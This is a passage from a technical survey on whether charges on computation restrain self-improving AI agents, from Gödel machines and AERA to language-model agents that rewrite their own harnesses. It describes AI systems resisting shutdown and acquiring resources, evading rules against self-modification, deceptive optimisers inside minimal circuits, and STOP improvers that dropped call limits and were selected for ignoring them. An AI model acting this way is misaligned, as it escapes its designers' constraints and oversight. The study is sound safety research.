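The machine could also use resources outside its own hardware. Schmidhuber supposes that it has a 100-year life and proves that it should spend 10 years building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. If it earns no reward during those 10 years, it only has to earn about 11% more per year with the new hardware than with the old to make up for the delay. A penalty for each instruction run on the original computer doesn't cover the materials or energy used, so the designer would have to add separate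 penalties for those.

The same rule can also make the machine smaller. If repeating one simple action as fast as possible brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber calls such environments uninteresting. In both cases, the resources that computation uses matter only relative to the reward that more computation can bring.

### Attempts to build one

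Steunebrink and Schmidhuber knew of no full implementation of the Gödel machine when they began theirs. They found that the original specification left several points unclear, including how to represent the future when calculating utility. Their version uses continuations, which describe what a program will do next. For example, a continuation might specify running routine A, then B or C depending on the result.

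The revised target theorem compares two continuations. In one, the machine waits until a chosen time and then runs the rewrite. In the other, it returns to the scheduler, which divides time between the solver and the searcher. The searcher can look for a formal proof of the inequality, or it can run both continuations on a copy of the machine's state until the answer is clear or the chosen time has passed.

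The new formula no longer includes the machine's lifetime. Utility is the expected sum of rewards over all remaining instructions, so a slow program scores lower only if the reward function, or the machine's model of what will happen, penalizes delay. The formula always uses the utility function of the machine deciding whether to rewrite itself. If it used the rewritten machine's function, a rewrite could be accepted just because it changed the function to give higher scores.

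Steunebrink and Schmidhuber consider it harmless to add a proof searcher to an existing solver. Before the first rewrite, the searcher uses only a fixed share of the processor, say 50%, so a computer twice as fast makes up for the lost time. But the computer still runs the extra steps, and if the utility function penalizes every step, a searcher that never finds anything doubles the penalty.

In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink about how far the work had come. Steunebrink had built Sleight, a system in which a running program can inspect and change its own code, variables and list of unfinished routines. A program can easily disable itself in Sleight, but it cannot crash the system that runs it.

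Sleight also lets a program choose when to inspect itself. It divides the program's work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gives about 50 million opportunities per second on an ordinary desktop computer. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

In October 2013, the Gödel machine was still under construction and the proofs were not finished. Steunebrink was still working on a description of Sleight's rules that a program running in Sleight could reason about. He mentioned Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, as a possible obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are usually designed for facts that stay the same during a proof, and here the facts include the changing state of the theorem prover itself.

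### Judging changes by their effects

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also worked on AERA, an architecture that needs no proofs. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) describe it as an architecture for machines that have to act in real time in environments their designers can't fully describe. They expect it to make the best effort possible with limited knowledge and resources, not to behave optimally.

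AERA starts with a small amount of code from its designers and adds to it by writing models, small pieces of code that link one pattern to another. For example, a model might link a person pointing at a cup to the person naming it. When the system observes the pointing, it predicts the name. If its goal is to hear the name, it can make the pointing a subgoal.

The system records whether each prediction succeeds. It tends to run reliable models more often and deletes those whose performance becomes unacceptable. It also deletes the models it has used least recently, which limits memory use.

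If AERA contained the lookup-table rewrite with the slow memory reads, it could measure that runs were taking 1,208 steps instead of the expected 10. A Gödel machine with the wrong axioms would already have adopted the rewrite because of its proof. However, AERA has to use a bad model for a while before it has evidence against it, and some mistakes can't be undone. It also judges models by how well they predict, so it can keep an accurate model that does little for the system's goals.

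Nivel and colleagues fix the code that runs AERA's models. They also bar the system from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, since this could let it escape its designers' constraints. A Gödel machine can change its utility function, but only after proving that the change is justified. AERA's restriction doesn't depend on proofs, but it also prevents the system from improving the protected parts.

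AERA has limited time and memory and decides how to divide them. It breaks its reasoning into small jobs and ranks them by urgency and estimated value to its goals. When resources are scarce, it postpones or drops the least valuable jobs. Running one job therefore means forgoing the value of whatever the system could have done instead, and that value rises when the system is busy.

The cap encourages efficiency and stops the system from growing beyond its hardware, but it does not reduce total computation. Suppose 150 jobs are waiting and the processor has time for 100. If the system finds a way to halve the time each job takes, it can run all 150 and has time for 50 more. Nivel and colleagues expect it to use such spare time on more speculative reasoning, which makes resources scarce again.

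Nivel and colleagues report that a prototype learned to take part in real-time multimodal dialogue with humans, which combines channels such as speech and gesture. It learned by observation while running, within fixed limits on time and memory. The task is more complex than the mazes and puzzles of the earlier learners. The result is weaker evidence for recursive self-improvement, because a system can learn a difficult task without becoming better at learning. The argument for recursive self-improvement is that better models direct the system's attention to more relevant events, from which it can learn still better models.

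Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was working on both AERA and the Gödel machine so as not to rely on just one. He was not too optimistic about starting a Gödel machine and waiting for results. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time with such systems, testing and correcting them as they would a child.

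## Whether a charge on computation restrains a self-improving agent: arguments from 2007 to 2023

Steunebrink compared his machines to a child, who learns mostly from the people and things around it. Other writers asked how much a program could gain by rewriting itself with no outside information. Mahoney (2008) put this question to an online mailing list in *Is there a model for RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). He wanted a model in which agents improve themselves without outside advice or an outside test of fitness. He also ruled out random changes followed by selection, which would exclude Tierra. One argument he listed against such a model was that no machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.

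### The limit on a successor's complexity

The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length in bits of the shortest description from which a fixed computer can reproduce its code. The code can be much longer than this description. For example, a lookup table of 5,000 answers makes a long program, but its complexity is little more than that of the program that computes the answers, because a short instruction to run that program on every input and store the results is enough to rebuild the table.

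Write K(p) for the complexity of program p, and suppose p takes no input and outputs another program, q. To describe q, take the shortest description of p and put a fixed instruction in front of it: rebuild p, run it, and output whatever it outputs. If the instruction has c bits, then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

and c is the same for every p and q. If K(p) is 1,000,000 and c is 200, the successor's complexity is at most 1,000,200, however long p runs before it writes q.

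The constant is necessary, as Peter de Blanc showed in the same discussion with a machine that outputs a copy of itself with its serial number raised by one. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many programs are no more complex than machine 1, so some machine in the series must be the first to exceed machine 1's complexity. The machine just before it therefore outputs a machine more complex than itself.

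Applying the inequality to each rewrite would allow n × c extra bits after n rewrites. The n-th successor has a shorter description, which consists of the first program, the number n, and an instruction to repeat the rewriting process n times. Writing n takes about log2 n bits, plus a smaller amount to mark where the number ends. The description of the millionth successor therefore need only be about 20 bits plus a constant longer than the first program, and that of the trillionth about 40 bits plus a constant. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy reports that Mahoney proved a bound of this form, and concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

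De Blanc's machines come close to the bound, since most numbers up to a million take about 20 bits to write. The machines' extra bits are only serial numbers, so even the complexity a series gains need not be useful.

The bound also rises with every bit the program reads. If the program reads a gigabyte of data before it rewrites itself, its successor may have up to 8 billion more bits of complexity. McCabe (2008) pointed out in *Is there a model for RSI?* that the input to any real device is enormously complex, which he thought made the issue moot. He also doubted that complexity was the right measure. A billion personal computers have about the same complexity as one, because "make a billion of these" is a short instruction, but they can do far more work.

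### Mahoney's definition of a goal

In September 2008 Mahoney announced a self-improving program, which he called rather trivial, and a draft paper that defined the term. Yampolskiy restates the definitions:

- A goal is a function G that gives every possible output a number.
- P(t) is what program P outputs when it receives t as input and runs for t steps. If P hasn't halted by then, the output counts as 0.
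- P has goal G at time t if some longer limit gives a higher score than t does, and no longer limit gives a lower one.

Roughly, a second program improves on the first if both have the goal and the second scores higher within the same number of steps. A program outputs its successor when given the special input −1. The first program is recursively self-improving if this produces an endless series in which each program improves on the one before.

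A series of programs can meet these conditions even if none of them learns anything. Let G be the output, and let program i start with i, add 1 for every 1,000 steps it is allowed to run, and output the total. With 5,000 steps, program 1 outputs 6 and program 2 outputs 7. Each successor is a copy with i raised by one, as in de Blanc's example. If we ignore the few extra steps needed to handle longer numbers, every program in the series improves on its predecessor.

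This model limits running time but does not penalize it. If a designer also subtracted 0.002 points per step, each 1,000 steps would gain 1 point and lose 2, so program 1 would do best with the shortest limit that lets it finish. Mahoney's definition depends only on how outputs rank by score. Replacing G with its square root would therefore leave every program here with the same goal, but it would change how long a program should run if steps were penalized.

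Denis (2008) objected in *A model of RSI* that "rewriting itself" is an illusion, since there is no real difference between a program and its data. The recursive program for the Towers of Hanoi keeps a stack of pending moves, and an observer could mistake that stack for a program that keeps changing. Mahoney agreed that his own definitions did not separate a self-improving program from an ordinary program with a goal. He proposed adding a requirement that the improvement use only information available at the start. Computer-aided design of faster computers might then count as self-improvement, but machine learning and human education would not.

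The objection matters for a penalty on code length because a program can keep its improved methods in a data file and follow them from there without its code growing. The designer therefore has to penalize the file's length as well.

A program without outside help must also judge its own successors. Mahoney considered tests that are hard to pass but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes. Universal Search has the same requirement. But Mahoney noted that nobody has proved that such problems are hard, and that choosing hard ones takes as much intelligence as solving them. He also imagined a parent and a modified copy setting each other problems, with the loser deleted. He expected the copy to be less intelligent on average and the contest to be too poor a test to make up for that.

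### A successor that is only faster

The limit on complexity holds however long the programs run. For example, a program that learns Go by playing against itself has nearly the same code whether it plays one practice game or 10^20, because only the number of games in the code changes. If it stores what it learned from 10^20 games in a successor, the successor's complexity is about the same, since repeating the practice would reproduce the successor. But the successor can play well immediately, without the impossibly long practice the original would need.

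*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers an argument from Twitter that intelligence is correct prediction and a better predictor must be more complex, so no program can output a better predictor than itself. But bad predictors can be complex too. A program that predicts the path of a ball from a hundred stored measurements may have thousands of bits, while a formula for the path is shorter and more accurate. The argument has some force against a program that is already the shortest one with its accuracy, but the first self-improving program is unlikely to be that compact.

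Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction has a similar gap. It supposes that a program that cannot solve a certain problem rewrites itself into one that can. Since the original program did the rewriting, it could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears if the problem must be solved by a deadline. Suppose the original would need 30 days and the deadline is one day. If it spends two days on a rewrite and the successor solves the problem in an hour, the two together take 49 hours and miss the first deadline, but from then on the successor can solve 24 such problems a day.

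The value of added speed depends on what the program could already do. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, notes that a faster computer can compute only what a slower one could compute eventually. He then supposes that hardware becomes 1,000 times faster in the ten years after the first program with human-level intelligence. The same software could then read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Hall finds it hard not to call such a program more powerful than a human. He leaves open whether a sped-up program of average human intelligence would improve itself or just get a lot of work done.

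Without outside information, then, a program's main remaining gain is efficiency. Charges on time and memory apply directly to it.

### The case for a charge

A designer could try to prevent self-improvement by keeping a program away from its own code. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, thinks this would fail against a capable program, which would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. A charge on computation has an advantage over a barrier because it is part of the utility function the program uses to judge its options. Omohundro argues that a program will protect its utility function, since a successor with a different one would do badly by the standard of the present one. If he is right, the program will also protect the charge and pass it on to its successors.

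Extra memory usually brings diminishing gains in speed, which also favours a charge. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) plots the size of the best program for a task against its average running time. The programs range from heavily compressed ones that run slowly to a lookup table for the whole task. Extra memory never slows the best program, but each added cell generally saves less time than the last. If each cell carries a positive charge, growth beyond some size therefore lowers the score.

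He uses the same curve to show how a program should divide a fixed amount of memory between two tasks. At the best division, one more cell saves as much time on the first task as on the second. He calls this the resource balance principle. Suppose the first task takes 1,000,000/s steps with s cells, the second takes 4,000,000/s, and there are 3,000 cells to share. If the cells are divided equally, the two tasks take about 3,333 steps in total. If the first task gets 1,000 cells and the second gets 2,000, the total falls to 3,000 steps, and one more cell would save about one step on either task.

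A penalty on each cell can replace a fixed memory limit. If the penalty for a cell equals the penalty for a step, the program stops at the same 3,000 cells. If the penalty for a cell is a quarter as large, it stops at 6,000. The stopping point also depends on how often each task runs. If each task runs 100 times and the designer applies the cell penalty only once, the best total is 30,000 cells.

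Omohundro argues that at some stage acting has a higher expected utility than thinking about acting, so a program would not go on forever considering what to do, then how to consider it, and so on. A time penalty makes the program reach that stage sooner.

Omohundro mentions an exception that weakens the case for charging for memory. If the utility function takes up a significant amount of storage, the program may gain by deleting parts it does not expect to use. He thought this unlikely to matter, but a charge on memory makes it more likely to matter. Suppose a clause takes 2,000 cells at 0.01 points each, and the program estimates one chance in a thousand that deleting it will lose 5,000 points. Keeping the clause loses 20 points, while deleting it loses 5 on average. The program would therefore delete the clause, which could be a safeguard the designer included for rare emergencies.

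### Efficiency and the demand for resources

A charge on computation encourages efficiency, but Omohundro argues that a self-improving program would become efficient anyway. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drives" for tendencies that advanced systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Better algorithms help with almost any goal because a single change improves everything the program does afterwards. More resources also help with almost any goal, and *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) lists four that every activity needs: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work).

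Omohundro's example is a program whose only goal is to win chess games. It gains by improving its algorithms, by preventing people from turning it off, and by acquiring more hardware. If it plans far enough ahead, it also gains by building spacecraft, because most matter and energy are in space. Omohundro says that goals with built-in limits on resource use can counteract this, but that the system will always be under pressure to get more resources.

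He also says in the same talk that a system need not follow a drive that contradicts its explicit goals. The two statements are consistent if a limit restrains only the use of the resources it covers. A charge on processor steps gives the chess program a reason to use fewer steps, but not less energy, money or land.

A charge on elapsed time can give a program a reason to acquire more machines. Suppose a job takes 10^12 steps, one machine performs 10^9 steps per second, and the designer charges 0.01 points per second of elapsed time. On one machine, the job takes 1,000 seconds and the program loses 10 points. If the work divides evenly among 1,000 machines, the job takes one second and the program loses 0.01 points, so it gains 9.99 points by taking over the other 999. Charging for processor time on every machine would remove that gain.

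The amount of computation an action takes is also a poor guide to the harm it does. At 1 point per million steps, the charge for a plan that takes 10 million steps to work out is 10 points. If the plan keeps the chess program running and its expected score from future games is 5,000 points, the charge barely affects the decision. Charging for computation would matter if the charges for playing future games exceeded the points earned from them, because the program would then score higher switched off.

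### When faster programs compute more

Greater efficiency can also increase the total amount of computation, because each further task incurs a smaller charge. The table shows the total steps the chess program uses before and after a rewrite that halves the steps per game, with a charge of 1 point per 1,000 steps. In the second and third rows, each further game is worth less than the one before.

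| Value of the games played | Total steps at 1,000 per game | Total steps at 500 per game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points each for the first 1,000, then nothing | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 1,000 × the natural logarithm of the number of games | 1 million | 1 million |
| 63.2 × the square root of the number of games | about 1 million | about 2 million |
| 0.8 points each, without limit | 0 | no limit |

In the first row, the program has a fixed amount of work to do, so the rewrite halves its computation. In the third, it plays four times as many games with half the steps per game, so its total computation doubles. In the last row, the penalty for playing a game is initially 1 point and the reward is 0.8, so the program does not play. The rewrite reduces the penalty to 0.5 points, which makes every further game worth playing.

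The charge in the last row rewarded the program for becoming efficient, and once it had, the charge no longer restrained it. A designer could raise the charge after each rewrite, but would have to know how efficient the program had become. The designer could instead give the program a goal that it can complete, as in the first row. The charge then lowers total computation, but most of the restraint comes from the limit on the goal.

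### Work done by other programs

Omohundro describes several ways a program could get around a rule against changing its own code. It could build a separate system with the new design, hire outside agents, or run improved code through an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions stored as data.

Interpreting code takes more processor steps than running it directly, so the third method doesn't reduce a charge on time if the designer counts every step, but it does avoid a charge on the length of the original code. Building a separate system avoids both charges if the designer counts only what the original program does. At 1 point per million steps, the charge for a calculation of 10^12 steps is 1,000,000 points. Starting another program to do it might take 100,000 steps, for a charge of 0.1 points. The parasites in Tierra also saved code by using a neighbour's, though nothing in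 Tierra had planned this.

Charging a program for everything it starts would cover the separate system. Hired agents are harder to cover because they choose their own methods, but the designer could charge the program for the money it spends on them. Neither charge would cover help the program gets by persuasion or theft.

A broader rule would charge for the difference an action makes to the total computation in the world. Calculating that difference requires predicting what everyone else would have done without the action. The rule would also penalize harmless actions, such as publishing an algorithm so useful that millions of people run it.

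### Agents that their environment computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) models an agent as part of its environment, which computes the agent and can modify it. In most earlier models, the agent exchanges actions and observations with the environment but is computed outside it. In Orseau and Ring's model, the designer chooses a starting program of limited length, and the agent then has only the time and space that its environment allows.

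This accounts for time and memory more realistically than a separate charge does. A slow agent loses opportunities because the world keeps changing while it computes. But a limit on the starting program does not limit what that program later becomes or builds. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) notes that self-modification may not even be definable for embedded agents, because no clear line separates the agent from its surroundings. A charge on the agent's computation needs the same line to determine which steps are the agent's own.

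Orseau and Ring also devised the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment cited by Yampolskiy in which an agent accepts a large enough reward for making itself less capable. A charge on time can create the same incentive. If a program earns 100 points a day and loses 90 to the charge on its computation, it nets 10. A rewrite that earns 15 points and loses 1 nets 14, so the program should adopt it and give up most of what it was achieving.

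In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares examined how embedded agents reason about their successors. In their model, an agent may act only after proving the action acceptable, and its successor follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of this kind can't show that everything it proves is true. The agent may therefore reject an obviously safe rewrite, such as one that only makes it faster.

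Relaxing the rule carelessly leads to the opposite failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button but can do so at any time. Each day it concludes that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, and none of them presses it. Yampolskiy lists this among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement, because a program could postpone a useful rewrite in the same way.

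A charge for each day of delay would help an agent that looks for the best action, since acting now would score higher than acting tomorrow. It would not help an agent that accepts the first action it can prove sufficient. It also would not remove the obstacle from Löb's theorem, which concerns what the agent can prove, however much computation the proof takes.

### Whether the smallest circuit can hide an optimiser

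Even if a charge covers all the computation, the program that does well on a task with the least computation might do so for the wrong reason. Paul Christiano raised the question in 2018, in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* A circuit is a fixed, loop-free network of simple logical operations called gates. A short program can run for a very long time by repeating instructions, but a circuit needs a gate for every operation, so its size limits both the length of its description and the amount of computation it does. Christiano used "daemon" to mean an unwanted optimiser inside the circuit, one that performs the task only because doing so serves some goal of its own.

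The smallest circuit probably has no daemon. Suppose a circuit uses 1,000,000 gates to perform the task and another 50,000 to compute whether performing it well serves its private goal. Those 50,000 gates give the same answer, yes, on every input the designer tests. A circuit without them that always performed the task would be smaller and produce the same results on those inputs, so the original was not the smallest.

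This assumes that the goal and the task use separate gates. If the circuit finds out how to do the task by pursuing its goal, removing the goal also removes the method.

Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that under certain assumptions the smallest circuit can be deceptive. This is one source of the earlier worry that a speed prior may not prevent deception. Suppose a circuit must handle 1,000 tasks and storing a solution to each takes 10,000 gates, or 10 million in total. If 2 million gates are enough to search for a solution when a task arrives, the smallest circuit will search. If the search prefers simple solutions, and the simplest one for some task is an optimiser with its own goal, the circuit will run that optimiser.

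This shows that a charge on computation does not guarantee a circuit without such an optimiser, but not how often one would appear, which depends on whether the tasks have simple deceptive solutions.

### Small mistakes that grow through self-modification

All these arguments depend on the assumption that the program judges its rewrites well. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, the 2016 paper that rejected penalties on self-modification, proved that a perfectly rational agent is not harmed by the option to rewrite itself if it judges future versions by its present utility function. Tětek and colleagues studied agents that are slightly imperfect.

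In their model, an agent receives between 0 and 1 point at each step. It values each later step at a fraction γ of the one before, so the most it can expect is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is 10 points. The agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, and the rewriting has no cost and no direct effect on the environment. Tětek and colleagues measure how much of the value still attainable after t steps the agent loses in the worst case. They consider four imperfections, each of a size set by a number ε or, for the last, by the gap between two discount factors:

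- An agent that doesn't always choose the best action can lose up to ε/γ^(t−1), until it has lost everything.
- An agent with a slightly wrong utility function can lose 2ε/(1 − γ).
- An agent with slightly wrong beliefs can lose 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).
- An agent with the wrong discount factor has a loss that depends on how far its factor is from the right one.

These bounds are tight up to a constant factor, and only the first grows with time. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the first starts at 0.01 points out of 10, passes 1 point at step 45 and reaches the full 10 points at step 67. The second is 0.2 points at every step, and the third is about 1.65.

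The growth comes from discounting. At step 1, the agent accepts any choice it values within 0.01 points of the best. A rewrite that will lose 1.03 points of value at step 45 counts for only 0.01 at step 1, because 0.9^44 is about 0.0097. The agent may therefore accept the rewrite, and the rewritten agent will carry out the bad plan at step 45. Without self-modification, the original agent would still be choosing at step 45, and would again stay within 0.01 of the best.

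An agent with slightly wrong knowledge does not have this problem, because it chooses perfectly given what it believes and never accepts a rewrite it judges to be worse. Heavier discounting makes the growth faster. With lighter discounting, where γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the same share of the maximum as before, the agent can lose everything by step 689 instead of step 67.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues note that their results do not imply that every such agent will do so badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way. A charge on computation could make matters worse, because an agent that stops deliberating early to save time will more often choose something slightly below the best, and a wrong choice is the only one of the four errors that grows.

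A charge on the rewriting itself could help. The model excludes such a charge, but the same reasoning extends to it. Suppose the agent loses 0.03 points for every rewrite and still tolerates errors of 0.01. A rewrite with no benefit is then at least 0.03 worse than leaving the program alone, so the agent rejects it. But if a rewrite brings an immediate gain of 0.05 and no better one is available, the agent may still accept a later loss that it values at up to 0.03 today. At step 45, such a loss could be about 3 of the 10 points.

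## Language-model agents that edit their own code under budgets, 2023 to 2026

Tětek and colleagues assumed that rewriting uses no resources. Since 2023, researchers have built self-modifying agents from language models. Finding and testing one rewrite can take these agents hours and cost hundreds of dollars, so the researchers set budgets.

A language model is a trained neural network that continues text, including program code. An agent combines the model with ordinary software that writes its instructions, lets it edit files and run commands, and decides when it stops. Researchers call this software a scaffold or harness. In the systems below, the model stays fixed and the agent rewrites the harness, in a loop of four steps:

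1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system records the results.
2. The model reads those results and the harness's code, and writes a changed version.
3. The changed version attempts some test tasks.
4. A rule decides whether to keep the new version, and which version makes the next rewrite.

These tests replace the proofs that the original Gödel machine required. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) call such a process self-evolution if accepted changes carry over to later runs and the system can keep making changes. They reserve "self-improvement" for gains established by comparison, because an acceptance rule can also keep changes that don't help.

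### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program, the improver, that prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to write better versions of a piece of code and returned the highest-scoring one. They then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each rewritten improver by the average score of its solutions to a training task, finding a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits.

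One rewritten improver also did better than the original on tasks it had not trained on. In one task, finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, the original improver's solutions scored 21.2% and the rewritten improver's scored 75.1%. With the weaker model GPT-3.5, rewriting made the improver worse on average.

Zelikman and colleagues capped the number of calls to the model, the number of answers per call, the number of times an improver could score a candidate, and the running time. A solution that took too long failed, but one that finished early earned nothing extra. The number of allowed calls multiplies when an improver works on itself. If an improver may make 10 model calls and 10 scoring calls per task, a round of self-improvement that tests 10 new improvers uses up to 200 calls for each training task.

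At first, the improver's instructions contained the limits on calls. GPT-4 often left them out for "simplification" when it revised the improver. When nothing enforced the limits, most of the early programs followed them, but programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those. Zelikman and colleagues moved the limits into the description of the utility function, which the model could read but was not rewriting.

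### Prices for money and time

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, included money and time in the score itself. Their agent can edit its whole codebase, and the version with the best score so far makes the next rewrite. The score for a problem is

U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300))

where p is the agent's success from 0 to 1, c is the cost in dollars and t is the time in seconds. There are also two caps. The agent may use at most $10 per problem, and the system cancels it after 300 seconds and halves its score.

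Suppose the agent solves a problem completely in 120 seconds for $2. Its score is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. If a rewrite cuts the time to 90 seconds but raises the cost to $3, the score is 0.5 + 0.175 + 0.175, which is still 0.85. Saving 30 seconds therefore offsets spending another dollar. A 10-percentage-point increase in success offsets an extra $2 or 60 seconds.

These weights can also make giving up worthwhile. An agent that stops immediately, at no cost, scores 0.5. An agent that takes 120 seconds and spends $2 loses 0.15, so it needs more than a 30% chance of success to score higher on average.

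Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rewrites, mostly with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tested each version on four benchmarks. The first used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs that people have checked for solvability, and the second used 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The other two tested how well the agent edited files and navigated a codebase. The table gives results for some versions. The last column is approximate because it applies the formula to the averages, weights the benchmarks equally, and deducts nothing for timeouts.

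| Version | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Cost per problem | Time per problem | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 65% | $1.91 | 130 s | 0.59 |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | $2.70 | 148 s | 0.57 |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | $2.03 | 126 s | 0.64 |
| 12 | 44% | 64% | $1.58 | 104 s | 0.67 |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | $2.20 | 117 s | 0.66 |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | $1.70 | 115 s | 0.68 |

Version 4 solved more than twice as many software repair tasks as version 0, but its score was slightly lower because it was slower, more expensive and worse at LiveCodeBench. Version 14 solved the most repair tasks, but version 12 scored higher because it was faster and cheaper. From version 0 to version 15, average cost fell by 11% and average time by 12%. Greater accuracy accounts for about four-fifths of the increase in the score.

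The agent became less economical in one respect, as its average use of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) rose from 240,000 to 300,000 per problem. The formula has no separate term for tokens, so using more of them lowers the score only by increasing the money and time spent.

Some of the increase from 17% to 51% may come from repairs that the first agent could have completed with more time than the 300-second cap allowed. Robeyns and colleagues note that the cap probably held down the early results, and that much of the initial improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs. The first agent could only overwrite whole files, while later versions changed just the relevant lines.

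The rewrites helped little on mathematics and science questions. The agent mostly passed these questions to a second model, o3-mini, which was already good at them. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some reasoning steps the agent added to its harness interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning and worsened the results.

The score includes the time and money that each version uses on the benchmarks, but not the time and money spent finding the rewrites. The run cost about $7,000. Version 15 saves 21 cents per problem compared with version 0, so the savings alone would cover that cost after about 33,000 problems. Whether the search is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on the value of the extra correct answers.

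### Searches with a budget but no price

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, scored each version of their agent without counting the resources it used. Their system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. A version's chance of being rewritten next is roughly proportional to its benchmark score and inversely proportional to the number of working versions it has already produced. Weak versions can still be chosen, because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better version later.

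The agent's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rewrites, which took about two weeks. To save computation, the system tested each new version on 10 tasks first, then on 50 more if it could still edit code, and on another 140 only if it was among the best. Every agent run also had a strict time limit. These measures limit the computation used by the search, but they don't reward an agent for finishing faster once it is within the time limit.

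One of the rewrites made the agent attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt. Without a penalty on cost, this change is an improvement whenever it raises accuracy. If the change raised an agent's cost from $2 to $6 and its time from 90 to 270 seconds, it would lose 0.25 points under Robeyns and colleagues' formula, and accuracy would have to rise by more than 50 percentage points to increase the total score.

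Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, also score agents only by the share of tasks they solve, but they changed how the search divides its budget. They had found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so their system pools each agent's test results with those of all its descendants.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to rewrite an agent when the agent and its descendants have a high combined pass rate on tests. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 28 of 40. A scores higher on its own, but the machine is more likely to rewrite B because B's combined rate is 60% (36/60), compared with 37% (22/60) for A. The choice is partly random, and becomes less random as the budget runs out.

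After each test, the system also decides whether to run another test or create a new agent. It creates one only if the number of agents so far is no more than the number of tests raised to the power 0.6. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. If every agent took the same 60 tests, 800 tests would be enough for only 13 agents.

Wang and colleagues compared the three systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All of them started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the tasks, and had a budget of 800 tests.

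| System | Tasks solved by the best agent | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 30 of 60 (50.0%) | did not finish |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 32 of 60 (53.3%) | 1,231 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 34 of 60 (56.7%) | 517 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine used 2.38 times as many processor hours as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Their accuracy differed by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 347 processor hours and its best agent solved 30.5% of the tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 2,385 hours and its best agent solved 27.1%. In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised accuracy from 53.2% to 61.4%.

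Wang and colleagues allocated these hours to the search, so they don't measure how fast the finished agent works. Part of the saving probably comes from better use of the processors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new rewrite or test as soon as a processor is free, instead of testing each new agent in a fixed sequence.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions if it knew exactly how good each agent's best descendant would be. They assume that each rewrite uses one unit of the budget and that nothing else, including the search for proofs, uses any. Schmidhuber counted the time his machine spent on proofs, so the result applies only to a simplified version of the machine.

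### A limit on how much more a rewrite may cost

Ganesan's *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that looks for better solutions to research problems and can edit its own instructions, tools and notes. By default, it can spend $4 on model calls per run, and Ganesan set a limit of $30 for each job it carried out without human help. An edited version of the agent must pass tests on two sets of tasks and cost at most 1.5 times as much as the current version.

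A large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh a penalty but not a cap. Suppose a rewrite raises the cost per problem from $2 to $3.10 and leaves the time unchanged. Robeyns and colleagues' formula subtracts 0.0275 points, so the rewrite is worthwhile if accuracy rises by more than 5.5 percentage points. The Infinity Machine's cap would rule out the rewrite whatever the gain in accuracy, because $3.10 is more than 1.5 times the original $2.

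A rewrite that raises the cost to $2.90 would pass the cost check even if it brought no benefit. The check's limit is relative to the current version's cost, so it rises each time the agent accepts a more expensive version. After ten rewrites that each raise the cost by half, the agent would cost about 58 times as much as at the start. The fixed limit of $4 per run would stop this growth.

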